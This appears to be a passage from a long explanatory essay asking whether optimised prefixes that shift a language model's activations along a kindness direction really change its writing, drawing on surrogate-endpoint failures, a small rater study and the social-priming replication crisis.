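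Researchers can avoid estimating b from natural variation by changing M themselves. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) does this by running a model on two inputs and swapping one layer's activations between them. Suppose a prefix raises the probability of a kind reply from 0.30 to 0.50, a total effect of 0.20. The researcher then runs the prompt without the prefix but pastes in the state the prefix would have produced. If the probability becomes 0.34, the indirect effect is 0.04. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the prompt with the prefix but pastes in the state from the run without it.

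Swapping a whole layer would test everything in the state, of which kindness is only a small part. To test d, the researcher must change only the state's position along d. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a direction that represents which language the model is using, and compares the result with random changes of the same size.

### Prentice's criteria and a surrogate that misled

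Medical statisticians have studied when one measure can stand in for another because waiting for deaths makes trials slow and expensive. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the criteria that follow from it. With prefixes as the treatments, they become:

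- The prefix changes behaviour.
- The prefix changes the state's position along d.
- Behaviour depends on that position.
- Once we know the position, knowing the prefix tells us nothing more about behaviour.

The last criterion requires c′ to be zero, so any two prefixes with the same shift must affect behaviour equally. In Season 2, the remark that the model is two months old scored slightly lower than the order to be cruel. By Prentice's standard, the remark should make replies at least about as unkind as the order does, which seems unlikely.

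Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about how many measures would qualify. He cited a large trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be valid for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

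The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a plausible surrogate can badly mislead. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether such drugs also reduced the risk of death. The trial assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had already improved. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent.

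Extra beats did correlate with death. But they may have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, or the drugs may have done harm in a way that didn't involve the beats. The investigators could not tell which. A prefix could fail in the same way if it raised the kindness score but also disrupted the model enough to make its replies worse.

A surrogate can also stop predicting well after years of doing so. Buyse and colleagues give the example of advanced colorectal cancer, where the time until a tumour grows once predicted treatment effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. By then, patients had more effective treatments available after their tumours grew, so a delay in growth predicted how long they would live less well.

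### Why a link may fail for optimised prefixes

Prefixes found by a search are a new kind of treatment in Prentice's sense. Suppose a prefix's score is the sum of K, which goes with kinder behaviour, and E, which doesn't. Among ordinary prefixes, let K and E vary independently with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. K then accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the score, and ordinary prefixes that score 0.04 have an average K of about 0.032, so the score is a good guide to their behaviour.

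Suppose a search adds 0.07 to the score of such a prefix by raising E alone. The new score is 0.11, about the same as the Arena's record. The old rule would estimate K at 0.088, but the actual K is still 0.032. The rule was right about ordinary prefixes, but the search has produced a prefix unlike those used to fit the rule. A measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target, which people often call Goodhart's law.

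A search will often favour E because nothing in it favours K. The program that found the leading string optimised only the score, which rose as much when a swap added 0.01 to E as when it added 0.01 to K. A person writing a kind sentence has a constraint the program lacks, because the words have to make sense as a request for kindness.

That constraint may also create the link among ordinary prefixes. The meaning of "be kind" can move a model's state along d and separately make its reply kinder, so the shift and the kinder reply would occur together even if the position along d had no effect on the reply. An unreadable string removes much of this shared meaning. If it still makes replies kinder, that is better evidence for mediation than the same result from a kind sentence. The evidence from the Arena's leading string is less clear because the string kept several emotional words. The Steering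 Arena study also mentions published work in which strings optimised for a random internal feature changed behaviour as much as strings optimised for the intended one, so the search itself may cause some of the effect.

The top-scoring optimised string scored far higher than any readable prefix, so using a line fitted to readable prefixes to predict its effect on behaviour would mean extrapolating far beyond the data and to a different kind of text. To find out whether the link between shift and behaviour holds for optimised strings, researchers would need to measure behaviour for a range of them, including some with low scores.

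## Did high-scoring prefixes change what the model wrote?

In August 2026, Padia tested whether the Arena's prefixes change the text that OLMo-3-32B writes. All three raters agreed that the model's continuations were kinder with the leading pro-human string in front. This is evidence against the objection that the string exploits the cosine without changing the writing. The study has much less evidence on the other prefixes, so it can't settle whether larger scores go with larger changes.

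### Prompts, prefixes and raters

For the Steering Arena study, Padia tested the seven prefixes whose Season 2 scores were listed earlier, from the top pro-human string to the top anti-human entry, and compared each with no prefix. The nonsense syllables and the fluent Italian, which scored near zero, served as controls.

He put each prefix before the same 50 unfinished sentences about everyday friction between people, such as "When the new hire made a mistake, I". None of these stems was among the 16 prompts that the Arena uses for scoring. The model added 40 tokens (about 30 words) to each combination of prefix and stem, which gave 400 continuations. It always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each combination has only one possible continuation.

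The raters were two language models from different companies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 5, and one human, who rated 54 pairs. Each pair showed a continuation with the prefix and one without it, labelled A and B, and the rater didn't know which was which. Padia had every pair judged twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and counted a verdict only if the same continuation won both times. This rule excludes all verdicts from a judge that always prefers A.

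In June, Padia asked OLMo-3-32B which of two continuations was kinder, as he describes in *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*. The model abstained or contradicted itself on 58 to 72 percent of pairs, whereas random guessing would lead to contradictions on only 50 percent. The same model's activations separated the better and worse responses perfectly, so being able to read a direction for kindness from a model's activations doesn't mean the model can answer questions about kindness.

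The two model judges also gave each continuation a kindness score and noted any repetition, incoherence, moralising or cruelty. The notes on repetition later proved essential. Padia chose not to tell the judges to ignore repetition, because that could have biased the effect he was trying to measure.

### What the leading string did

As noted earlier, the human preferred the continuations with the leading string by 14 to 2. A sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would happen if the string made no difference and each verdict were a coin flip. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible sequences of 16 flips. Of these, 120 have exactly 14 heads, 16 have 15 and one has 16. Doubling the total to allow for equally uneven splits the other way gives

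p = 2 × (120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004

The split is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but 16 verdicts are too few to measure the preference precisely. This person's true rate of favouring the string could be anywhere from about 62 to 98 percent. We also can't tell from one rater how many other people would share the preference.

DeepSeek's average kindness score rose by 0.556 with the string (p = 0.005) and Claude's by 0.796 (p = 0.0005). These gains are noticeable, given that DeepSeek's average for the unprefixed texts was around 3. But if the p-values come from comparing the two versions of each stem, the average gain is only about half the standard deviation of the gains, which would mean roughly a third of the stems got no kinder.

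The result is interesting because Li's search optimised only the score and used no ratings of text. Kind continuations would have been unsurprising if the search had rewarded them.

Neither control had a clear effect. Padia first described the controls as moving the model's state as far overall as the leading string does, but later corrected this, as their total displacements differ from the string's by 28 and 18 percent. The controls still moved the state a comparable distance, but barely along d. So a general disturbance of about this size is probably not enough to make the text kinder.

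Surprisingly, the gibberish string also made the text more coherent. Without a prefix, one judge found that 14 of the 50 continuations got stuck in a loop, and the other found 12. With the string, only one did. This suggests another explanation for the kinder ratings, since judges may mark down repetitive text whatever its attitude to people.

Removing loops probably accounts for some of the gain but not all of it. An average gain of 0.556 over 50 stems is about 28 points in total. If all of it came from the 13 or so stems where the string removed a loop, DeepSeek's score would have to rise by more than 2 points on each of them. The same calculation for Claude gives about 3 points. Those rises seem too large, since a typical unprefixed text scores about 3 points. The human's verdicts are even harder to explain this way, because the same person tended to prefer looping text when judging the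 top anti-human entry.

The effect could also have come from the model copying the string's emotional words. Padia removed every pair in which one of the string's first names, or a word such as "hurt" or "calm", reappeared in the continuation, and the effect held for all three raters. This rules out simple copying, but the words could still have set a gentler tone without reappearing.

### How the first figures came to be too large

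Padia originally published gains of +0.87 from DeepSeek and +0.91 from Claude. He measured each prefix's gain against the ratings that the unprefixed texts received when they appeared beside that prefix's continuations. DeepSeek's average for the same 50 unprefixed texts was 2.77 beside the leading string's continuations and 3.39 beside the top anti-human entry's. An ordinary text probably looks less kind beside a considerate one than beside a broken one.

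DeepSeek's gain of 0.87 over a baseline of 2.77 means that its continuations with the string averaged 3.64. The corrected gain of 0.556 then implies a fixed baseline of about 3.08, roughly midway between the two drifting baselines. Across the study, using one baseline for every prefix reduced the effects by 13 to 37 percent, and none changed sign.

The correction may be incomplete. The judge gave the continuations with the string a score of 3.64 when it saw them beside ordinary texts, and the contrast could have raised that score just as it lowered the baseline. Having the judge see each text on its own would avoid this problem. The problem affects the human's 14-to-2 result less, because choosing between two texts already requires comparing them.

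### Why Padia withdrew the anti-human result

Padia has withdrawn his figure for the top anti-human entry and asks people not to cite it. He had reported that the entry made the text less kind by nearly as much as the leading string had made it kinder, with a p-value of 0.0005.

This happened because the prefix had mostly made the model incoherent, not cruel. One judge noted looping in 39 of the 50 continuations with this prefix, and the other noted it in 30. The human, however, preferred the continuations with the anti-human prefix by 14 to 3 (p = 0.013 on the same sign test). A reader who saw only the human's verdicts could have concluded that the most anti-human prefix on the board makes the model kinder.

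Padia's explanation is that empty text reads as less unkind than a real opinion. Suppose the model continues the sentence about the new hire's mistake with "told her to be more careful" in one version, and repeats "I was" until it runs out of tokens in the other. Someone forced to choose may call the second version kinder because nobody is told off, or less kind because it contains no kindness. Both answers are defensible, but neither measures how the prefix affects the way the model treats people.

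Padia also compared each model judge with the human, on pairs where both had given a consistent verdict:

| Prefix | Claude agreed with the human | DeepSeek agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Top pro-human string | 80% | 83% |
| Readable kindness instruction | 82% | 55% |
| Top anti-human entry | 55% | 33% |

Pooling the two judges, he reports 81 percent agreement on coherent text and 42 percent on degenerate text (p = 0.005). The higher figure is about the rate at which two people usually agree on ratings of this kind. He concludes that a model judge's ratings are trustworthy on coherent text but worthless on degenerate text.

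The second half of that conclusion is convincing, but the first is too generous, because the 81 percent applies only to the leading string. A plain kindness instruction is unlikely to have wrecked the text, yet DeepSeek agreed with the human on only 55 percent of those pairs, barely above chance. The samples are also small, since agreement on 22 of 27 verdicts and 11 of 26 would produce the pooled percentages. With 26 verdicts, 42 percent isn't reliably below chance. Both judges rated the same pairs, so the verdicts aren't independent and the p-value is somewhat too low. The figures do support checking each judge against people separately for every prefix.

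### The anti-human board and the earlier transfer result

The anti-human entries looked more trustworthy in June because far more of them kept the same sign on both Llama models, but the only clear change in behaviour in August came from a pro-human entry.

These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different prefixes and different measurements. The highest-scoring prefixes in June were readable sentences, and the anti-human one was a promise to answer with cold contempt and impatience. By August, prefixes with much more extreme scores had replaced them. The transfer test measured activations in other models, while the behavioural study examined text from OLMo-3-32B. A string could depend entirely on quirks of OLMo and still change what OLMo writes.

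The cold-contempt sentence would have been a better test of the anti-human end. It scored negative on all three models, and a fluent sentence is less likely to send the model into a loop. If the model then wrote something callous, raters could recognise it.

They might still find little. The Steering Arena limitations page reports that when Padia steered the model with the same direction, adding d at layer 24 reliably made the text kinder, but subtracting it had only a weak effect and sometimes made the model more considerate. In June he had recorded a prediction that, in human ratings of steered text, adding d would clearly beat the baseline and subtracting it would come closer to a tie. The August study doesn't settle that prediction because it tested prefixes rather than steering. He now advises reading the anti-human board as a list of the least pro-human prefixes, since nobody has shown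 that they cause cruelty.

### Do the changes follow the scores?

For the score to predict behaviour, prefixes with larger scores should change the text more. The study's published results, set beside the scores, look like this:

| Prefix | Season 2 score | Effect on kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Top pro-human string | +0.1077 | Kinder, according to all three raters |
| Readable kindness instruction | +0.0403 | Raters did not all agree |
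| Nonsense syllables | +0.0071 | No clear effect |
| Fluent Italian | +0.0014 | No clear effect |
| No prefix | 0 | Baseline |
| Instruction to be cruel | −0.0274 | No effect size given |
| "You are two months old." | −0.0317 | No effect size given |
| Top anti-human entry | −0.1291 | Withdrawn |

The results for the higher-scoring half of the prefixes fit the prediction. The prefix with by far the highest score had the clearest effect, the instruction with a middling score had a doubtful effect, and the controls had no visible effect. But only four prefixes are informative here. If their true effects were unrelated to their scores, the highest-scoring prefix would still have the largest effect and the instruction the second largest about one time in 12.

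The study was also too small to detect the effects that modest scores would predict. Judging by its p-value, DeepSeek's +0.556 has a standard error of about 0.2. If effects were proportional to scores, the readable instruction should raise DeepSeek's rating by 0.556 × 0.0403/0.1077, or about 0.21. That is roughly one standard error, too small to distinguish from noise. Padia would need around 350 stems instead of 50 to have a good chance of detecting it. For the same reason, the results for the two controls make an effect as large as the leader's unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

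The instruction to be cruel may be the most informative prefix in the study. Its score is only about a fifth as far from zero as the top anti-human entry's. Under the same proportional rule, this instruction and the remark about being two months old should each lower DeepSeek's rating by about 0.15, too little to notice. If the instruction made the text much nastier and the remark did not, someone reading the two prefixes would clearly have predicted their effects better than the score did.

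A base model might also ignore a bare command, in which case the reader would have been wrong to disagree with the score. The Steering Arena repository includes all 400 continuations, so others can rate these two prefixes without running the model.

Even the leading string succeeded only on a narrow measure. Padia made d from 15 kinds of value, but the raters scored only warmth towards people, on stems that were already about kindness. He later had the 400 continuations rated again for honesty. The leading string changed the honesty rating by −0.108 (p = 0.55), so there is no sign that it made the model less honest. This is weak evidence, because honesty wasn't at stake in 45 of the 50 stems.

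### Shuffled tokens, random directions and other tasks

Two missing controls limit what we can conclude about why the string worked. Padia has not tested the same 19 words in a shuffled order. If the shuffled version scored much lower but made the text just as kind, the words themselves would be the likely cause and the shift would matter little. The nonsense syllables can't replace this test because they are only six words long and have no emotional content.

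The other missing control is a string found by an equally thorough search that targets a random direction. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) ran this control on other models in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. They found that the choice of direction mattered, which the work Padia mentions did not find.

They searched for eight-token strings to add to multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The search lowered the cosine between the model's state and a direction for an unwanted trait, with an adjustable penalty for improbable text. Apart from that penalty, this is close to the Arena's score with the sign reversed. The outcome was the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the unwanted answer. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

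| Unwanted answer | No string | Handwritten instruction | String aimed at the trait's direction | String aimed at a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 80.2% | 74.2% | 54.4% | 80.1% |
| Falsehoods | 51.5% | 46.9% | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| Short-term reward | 55.7% | 45.3% | 37.2% | 53.3% |

Strings aimed at the right direction reduced all three traits, while strings aimed at a random direction reduced none of them by much. This makes it less likely that the search alone explains the Arena's result. But the random-direction strings raised the rate of falsehoods by nearly 18 percentage points, and by almost 27 on Gemma. So a search against an arbitrary direction can change behaviour a great deal, and in the Arena a string found this way might happen to make the text kinder.

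There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. Saini and colleagues chose among the candidate strings by testing them on validation questions, so their search, unlike Li's, used the model's behaviour in its last step. Some of the strings also contained the letter of the preferred answer, as in "apol al al b". The agreeable answer was often labelled A, so a model that copied a nearby "b" would appear less sycophantic even if its assessment of the question hadn't changed. Llama and Qwen also both reached sycophancy scores near 50 percent, which is what choosing at random would produce.

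A task with a more obvious outcome, such as answering in German, avoids most disputes over ratings. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) made a steering vector for this task from the mean difference between German and English text. Akar recorded the activations it produced, then used a modified GCG search to find a string that produced similar activations when placed after the prompt. The string reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly, and strings trained on many prompts also worked on new prompts and other models.

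Raters can easily tell whether a reply is in German, so this is good evidence that a string found through activations alone can change what a model writes. It is less direct evidence about the Arena's score, because Akar matched whole activations at four layers and several token positions, while a prefix can get a top Arena score by changing one cosine at one token, with almost no constraint on the rest of the state.

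## What did the replication crisis in priming research show?

The evidence that the Arena's prefixes change behaviour comes mostly from one small study, run by the person who made the value direction. Social psychologists once had much more evidence for a similar claim about people. From the 1990s onwards, they published hundreds of experiments in which a few words that people came across in passing seemed to activate an idea in their minds and so change what they did. When independent researchers repeated some of the experiments, they did not find these changes in behaviour.

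### Word recognition and social behaviour

Priming means that encountering one thing makes related ideas easier to bring to mind. In early experiments, people saw a string of letters and had to decide as fast as possible whether it was a word. They recognised "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane", as *On the psychology of environmental preferences* recounts. The usual explanation, called spreading activation, is that memory is a network of linked concepts, and activating one concept partly activates those linked to it.

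This is semantic priming, and the evidence for it is strong. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) of 88 such effects from words that people saw too briefly to notice. The average effect size d was 0.80, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Smaller studies did not report significantly larger effects. Such a difference often appears when failed studies go unpublished.

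In social priming, the activated idea also changes how people judge others or behave. In one early demonstration, people who had unscrambled sentences about hostile acts rated a man called Donald as more hostile than others did. In another, images of money made people work harder and help less. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes both experiments. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who scored 13 percent better on a trivia test after a prime about professors than after one about football hooligans.

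The theory therefore has two steps: a word activates a concept, and the active concept changes behaviour. Evidence from semantic priming supports the first step, and the dispute is about the second. A claim that prefixes change a language model's behaviour by shifting its activations has the same two steps, but researchers can record the model's activations instead of inferring them.

### The elderly-walking experiment

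The best-known social priming result comes from Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996). Students unscrambled sentences, which for half the students included words related to old age. The experimenter then sent them to another room, and someone with a stopwatch timed their walk down the hallway. Students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, with a d of 1.04, equivalent to a gap of about 16 points on an IQ test. A repeat of the experiment gave a d of 0.79. Each study had only 30 participants. *Elderly Priming*, a post on Replication Index, a blog highly critical of this field, describes what happened next.

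The small samples partly explain why the effects looked so large. With 15 people per group, a difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if d is at least

2.05 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.75

where 2.05 is the threshold for the t statistic. Any significant result from a study this size therefore looks large, even if the true effect is small. Replication Index estimates a true effect of 0.42 from the studies available in 2012. If that is right, each of Bargh's experiments had about a 20 percent chance of reaching significance, and the chance that both would was about 4 percent.

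Later experiments usually found weaker effects:

| Study | d for old-age words against a neutral control |
|---|---|
| Bargh and colleagues, 1996 | 1.04 and 0.79 |
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Hull and colleagues, 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54 |
| Cesario and colleagues, 2006 | 0.23 |
| Jefferis and Fazio, 2008 | −0.05 |
| Wyer, 2011 | 0.70 |

None of the results from 1998 to 2008 was significant, but few people saw them as failures because each article also reported a different result that was significant. The 1998 article focused on students who also had to judge a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, and who walked faster than everyone else. It reported that the ordinary old-age words had done little, and suggested that a judgement task before the walk had removed most of the effect. Hull and colleagues found slowing only among people high in self-consciousness.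 Researchers thus explained a series of weak results by proposing conditions under which priming was supposed to work.

Doyen and colleagues (2012) explicitly reported a failed replication. They tested 120 people, replaced the stopwatch with automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a second experiment with 50 people, they led some experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and others to expect them to walk fast. By the automatic timer, participants given the old-age words did walk more slowly, but only when their experimenter expected it. Stopwatch times followed the experimenters' expectations even more closely. Expectations could thus affect the result both through how experimenters treated participants and through how they used the stopwatch.

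Bargh replied that in his 1996 study neither the experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch had known who received which words. If so, the experimenters' expectations probably don't explain his result, but this doesn't explain why a study four times as large found no effect. He also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, although Doyen and colleagues had chosen their priming words by surveying 80 local people about old age.

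A single failed replication can be weak evidence against a small effect. With 120 people, Doyen's first experiment was almost certain to detect an effect of 0.79, the size Bargh reported, so its failure to find one was good evidence against an effect that large. But it had only a 44 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, the average in the priming literature according to Weingarten, Chen and colleagues in *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016).

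### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. These replications covered 49 original findings and had 30,372 participants in total, about ten times as many as the original studies. The average effect size fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications, and only 12 of the 70 replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

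All 12 successful replications came from teams that included an author of the original study. Such teams ran 18 of the replications, with an average d of 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52, none of which succeeded, with an average d of 0.002.

Weingarten and colleagues had argued in advance that many failures would mean little. The typical priming study had about 24 people per group and only a 20 percent chance of detecting the average effect, so they expected four failures for every success even if priming was real. Small samples can't explain 52 failures in a row. If each replication had a 20 percent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.8^52, or about 1 in 100,000. Most of the replications also had more than 24 people per group. If there was no effect, we would expect about one success by luck, and it would not be surprising to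 see none.

Defenders have said that priming is delicate and that the original researchers may have created poorly understood conditions that others missed. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and all of them would have had to miss those conditions. They mention that the original researchers may instead have left out results that didn't show the predicted effect. Two of their comparisons fit this explanation. Only 1 of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before collecting or analysing the data, which makes it harder to report only what worked. The successful replications also had a median of 60 participants and the unsuccessful ones 132, although a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample. These comparisons are not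 separate evidence, because independent teams probably also preregistered more often and tested more people.

The independent teams tried to replicate 35 of the original findings, which they did not choose at random. They may have picked ones they already doubted, so a social priming effect they didn't test could still be real. But anyone who wants to rely on such an effect now needs an independent replication of it.

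### The case for priming

The best argument for social priming comes from pooling studies. Weingarten and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people encountered words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.33 to 0.35. Dai and colleagues included pictures and less direct primes, such as money and religion, and pooled 862 effects from 351 studies. Their average was 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40). They describe priming as real and robust after corrections for publication bias.

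Both teams looked for moderators, conditions that make an effect larger or smaller, because these could explain why replications fail. In Weingarten's data, primes had an average effect of about 0.44 when people valued the outcome and 0.21 when they didn't. Words about achievement, for example, might help only students who care about achieving, so a replication could fail because its participants cared less. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, defend workplace priming on similar grounds. Their moderators are whether the prime fits the context, whether it is a picture or words, and whether the study takes place in a laboratory or a workplace.

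The two meta-analyses differ on how the value of a goal affects priming. Where researchers raised the value, Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.63, roughly double the usual one. Dai and colleagues found that behavioural primes (those that suggest a particular action) had an effect of 0.40 when researchers raised the value and 0.38 when they did not manipulate it. In their data, only lowering the value made a difference, reversing the effect of behavioural primes to −0.45, but just 8 of the 862 effects came from conditions with lowered value. Moderators also need independent tests, and the finding for this one changed between two meta-analyses that share an author.

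### Publication bias

A meta-analysis inherits the faults of the studies in it. If researchers mostly publish experiments that worked, averaging them gives a precise estimate of the wrong number. Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 in published studies and 0.10 in unpublished ones. Dai and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.39 against 0.26, and tried several corrections:

| How Dai and colleagues estimated the effect | d |
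|---|---|
| All studies, no correction | 0.37 |
| Adjustment for larger effects in small studies, using their variance | 0.29 |
| The same adjustment, using the square root of the variance | 0.15 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| The same, allowing for several results from one study | 0.14 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
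| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

The answer depends heavily on how studies were selected for publication. Dai and colleagues prefer to assume selection in either direction because their data include negative effects. But a researcher who predicts that old-age words will slow people down probably has more trouble publishing a null result than a positive one, and a significant speeding-up would be awkward too. Selection for the predicted direction therefore seems at least as plausible. It may have been less severe than assumed in the model that gives 0.03, so the true value could be anywhere between 0.03 and about 0.3.

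Dai and colleagues do not consider the preregistered result decisive, because it rests on only 13 effects. They add that people who run replications also make choices that can produce a null result, and that journals may now prefer failed replications. These cautions are reasonable, but the confidence interval for the preregistered studies runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which excludes the overall average of 0.37. Dai and colleagues also report the same pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of money priming by Lodder and colleagues (2019), where the average d was 0.31 across all 246 effects and 0.01 in preregistered studies.

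### What a new study should expect

Even an unbiased average of 0.37 wouldn't mean that the next priming experiment will work. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average over all studies. A prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new study is likely to lie, so it also has to include how much true effects differ from one study to another:

confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × SE

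prediction interval = mean ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the mean and τ² is the variance of the true effects. Collecting more studies shrinks SE towards zero but does not change τ².

Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticises Dai and colleagues for reporting only the first interval. Their published figures are enough to calculate the second, the prediction interval. The standard error is about 0.017, and the variances between samples and between effects are 0.030 and 0.130, which add up to a τ² of 0.160. This gives a prediction interval of 0.37 ± 0.78, or about −0.4 to 1.15. If true effects follow a bell curve, around 18 percent of them are below zero, meaning the prime changes behaviour in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Lodder's money-priming figures (τ² = 0.117) give a similar interval, from about −0.4 to 1.0.

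Some of this variation is unsurprising, because the primes ranged from religious words to dieting posters and the outcomes from charity donations to word puzzles. A particular prime might reliably affect a particular behaviour, but we can't tell which from the average, and the moderators that might have narrowed the interval aren't well established. Mac Giolla's independent replications have a prediction interval of only −0.02 to 0.03. Those studies also used many primes and outcomes, and their results varied no more than chance would produce if every true effect were about zero.

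### Implicit measures moved and behaviour hardly did

Research on implicit measures tests something closer to an activation shift. Psychologists use these measures to infer people's mental associations from their behaviour, without asking them to report the associations. For example, if people classify "good" faster than "bad" after seeing the word "flower", psychologists take this as a sign that they associate flowers with good things. Psychologists hoped that changing such associations could reduce discrimination or addiction, where people often act against their stated intentions.

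*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit measures, but often weakly (d below 0.30). Those that linked concepts together, gave people a goal or strained their mental resources changed them most. The procedures had smaller and less consistent effects on the attitudes people reported, and trivial effects on behaviour. Changes in implicit measures did not mediate changes in behaviour.

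An effect usually shrinks at each step of a causal chain, so the small effects on behaviour don't by themselves refute the theory. If a procedure moves an implicit measure by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation on that measure changes behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, the expected effect on behaviour is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. A study would need over 4,000 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that, and almost no laboratory study is that large. The absence of mediation is more damaging, although errors in measuring either the implicit response or the behaviour could also hide a weak relationship between them.

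Forscher and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for this result. Scores on implicit tasks partly reflect abilities such as switching between tasks and inhibiting impulses, which add noise. Some procedures, such as telling people to fake their answers, change the score without changing the association. Many theories also hold that automatic associations guide behaviour mainly when people lack the motivation or opportunity to reflect, so an experiment that gives participants time to think might find no effect. Most of the studies used a single brief session, and the changes may have been too short-lived to affect behaviour. It is also possible that the associations these tasks measure have little influence on behaviour. The researchers couldn't determine how much each of these contributed, but any of them would make a change in an implicit score a poor predictor of behaviour.

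### Did more primes produce larger effects?

If an active concept changes behaviour, a stronger dose of the prime might change it more. Priming experiments varied the dose in one sense, since some mixed the relevant words with neutral ones and others used only relevant words. *Schoolbook Texts* extends the idea to education and suggests that books with more achievement words should improve pupils' performance, with the benefit accumulating over time.

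Both large meta-analyses tested whether the proportion of relevant words changed the size of the priming effect, and neither found a significant difference. Weingarten and colleagues estimated a d of about 0.35 for high proportions and 0.29 for low ones. Dai and colleagues, after adjusting for other features of the studies, estimated that going from no relevant words to all of them would change d by −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. The proportion is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, at least over the range that researchers tried, which in Weingarten's data was from a quarter of the words to all of them.

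A flat line over that range could mean either that a few words are enough to activate the concept fully or that the words don't affect behaviour at all. Studies with very low doses could distinguish the two, because under the first explanation the effect has to fall to zero somewhere below a quarter. The meta-analyses also compared different studies, whose primes and participants differed in many other ways, so randomly assigning people to different doses within one experiment would be a better test.

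The proportion of priming words in a list measures how much of the prime people received, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the concept became active in their minds. Two lists with the same proportion could affect people's mental states very differently. Similarly, the number of kind words in a prefix is a poor measure of the activation shift it causes, so these null results are weak evidence about whether a larger shift would matter.

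The number of primes was also disputed in the walking experiment. Bargh said that Doyen's team had put an old-age word in all 30 sentences, which could make people notice the theme and cancel the effect. This may be so, since participants could often identify the theme when asked directly, though nearly all denied seeing any connection with their walking. But the pooled studies show no general tendency for all-prime lists to produce weaker effects than mixed ones. If failures can be explained by either too few primes or too many, researchers need to specify the right number in advance.

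### Lessons for testing prefixes

A shift in a language model's activations is more like responding faster to "nurse" after reading "doctor" than like walking more slowly after reading words about old age. Priming researchers had good evidence that words activate concepts, and assumed that behaviour would follow. Recording the shift more precisely, or at more layers, instead of measuring the model's replies would repeat their mistake.

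Padia hid the prefixes from his raters, so their expectations about a prefix could not bias their ratings the way experimenters' expectations biased the stopwatch timings. But a researcher's expectations can still affect the results earlier, when choosing the prompts or deciding which outputs are too broken to count. Doyen's second experiment is a reason to settle those choices before looking at any results.

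Tests on a model are so easy to run that they can make selective reporting worse, because researchers have more results to choose from. If a researcher tested the shift at each of OLMo-3-32B's 64 layers for a link with behaviour, and no link existed, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96 percent, assuming independent tests. The real figure would be lower because the tests wouldn't be independent, but the researcher could also try several directions, prompt sets and judges. Preregistration is as useful here as in psychology, and easier, since the whole analysis can be written as a program beforehand.

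The sample also has to contain enough prefixes. Suppose that 40 kindness prefixes raise kindness ratings by an average of 0.3 points in a test, and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. The confidence interval for the average is about 0.2 to 0.4, but the prediction interval for a new prefix is about −0.3 to 0.9. A developer who plans to use one new prefix needs the prediction interval, and generating a million replies with the original 40 prefixes would hardly narrow it.

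### How models differ from people

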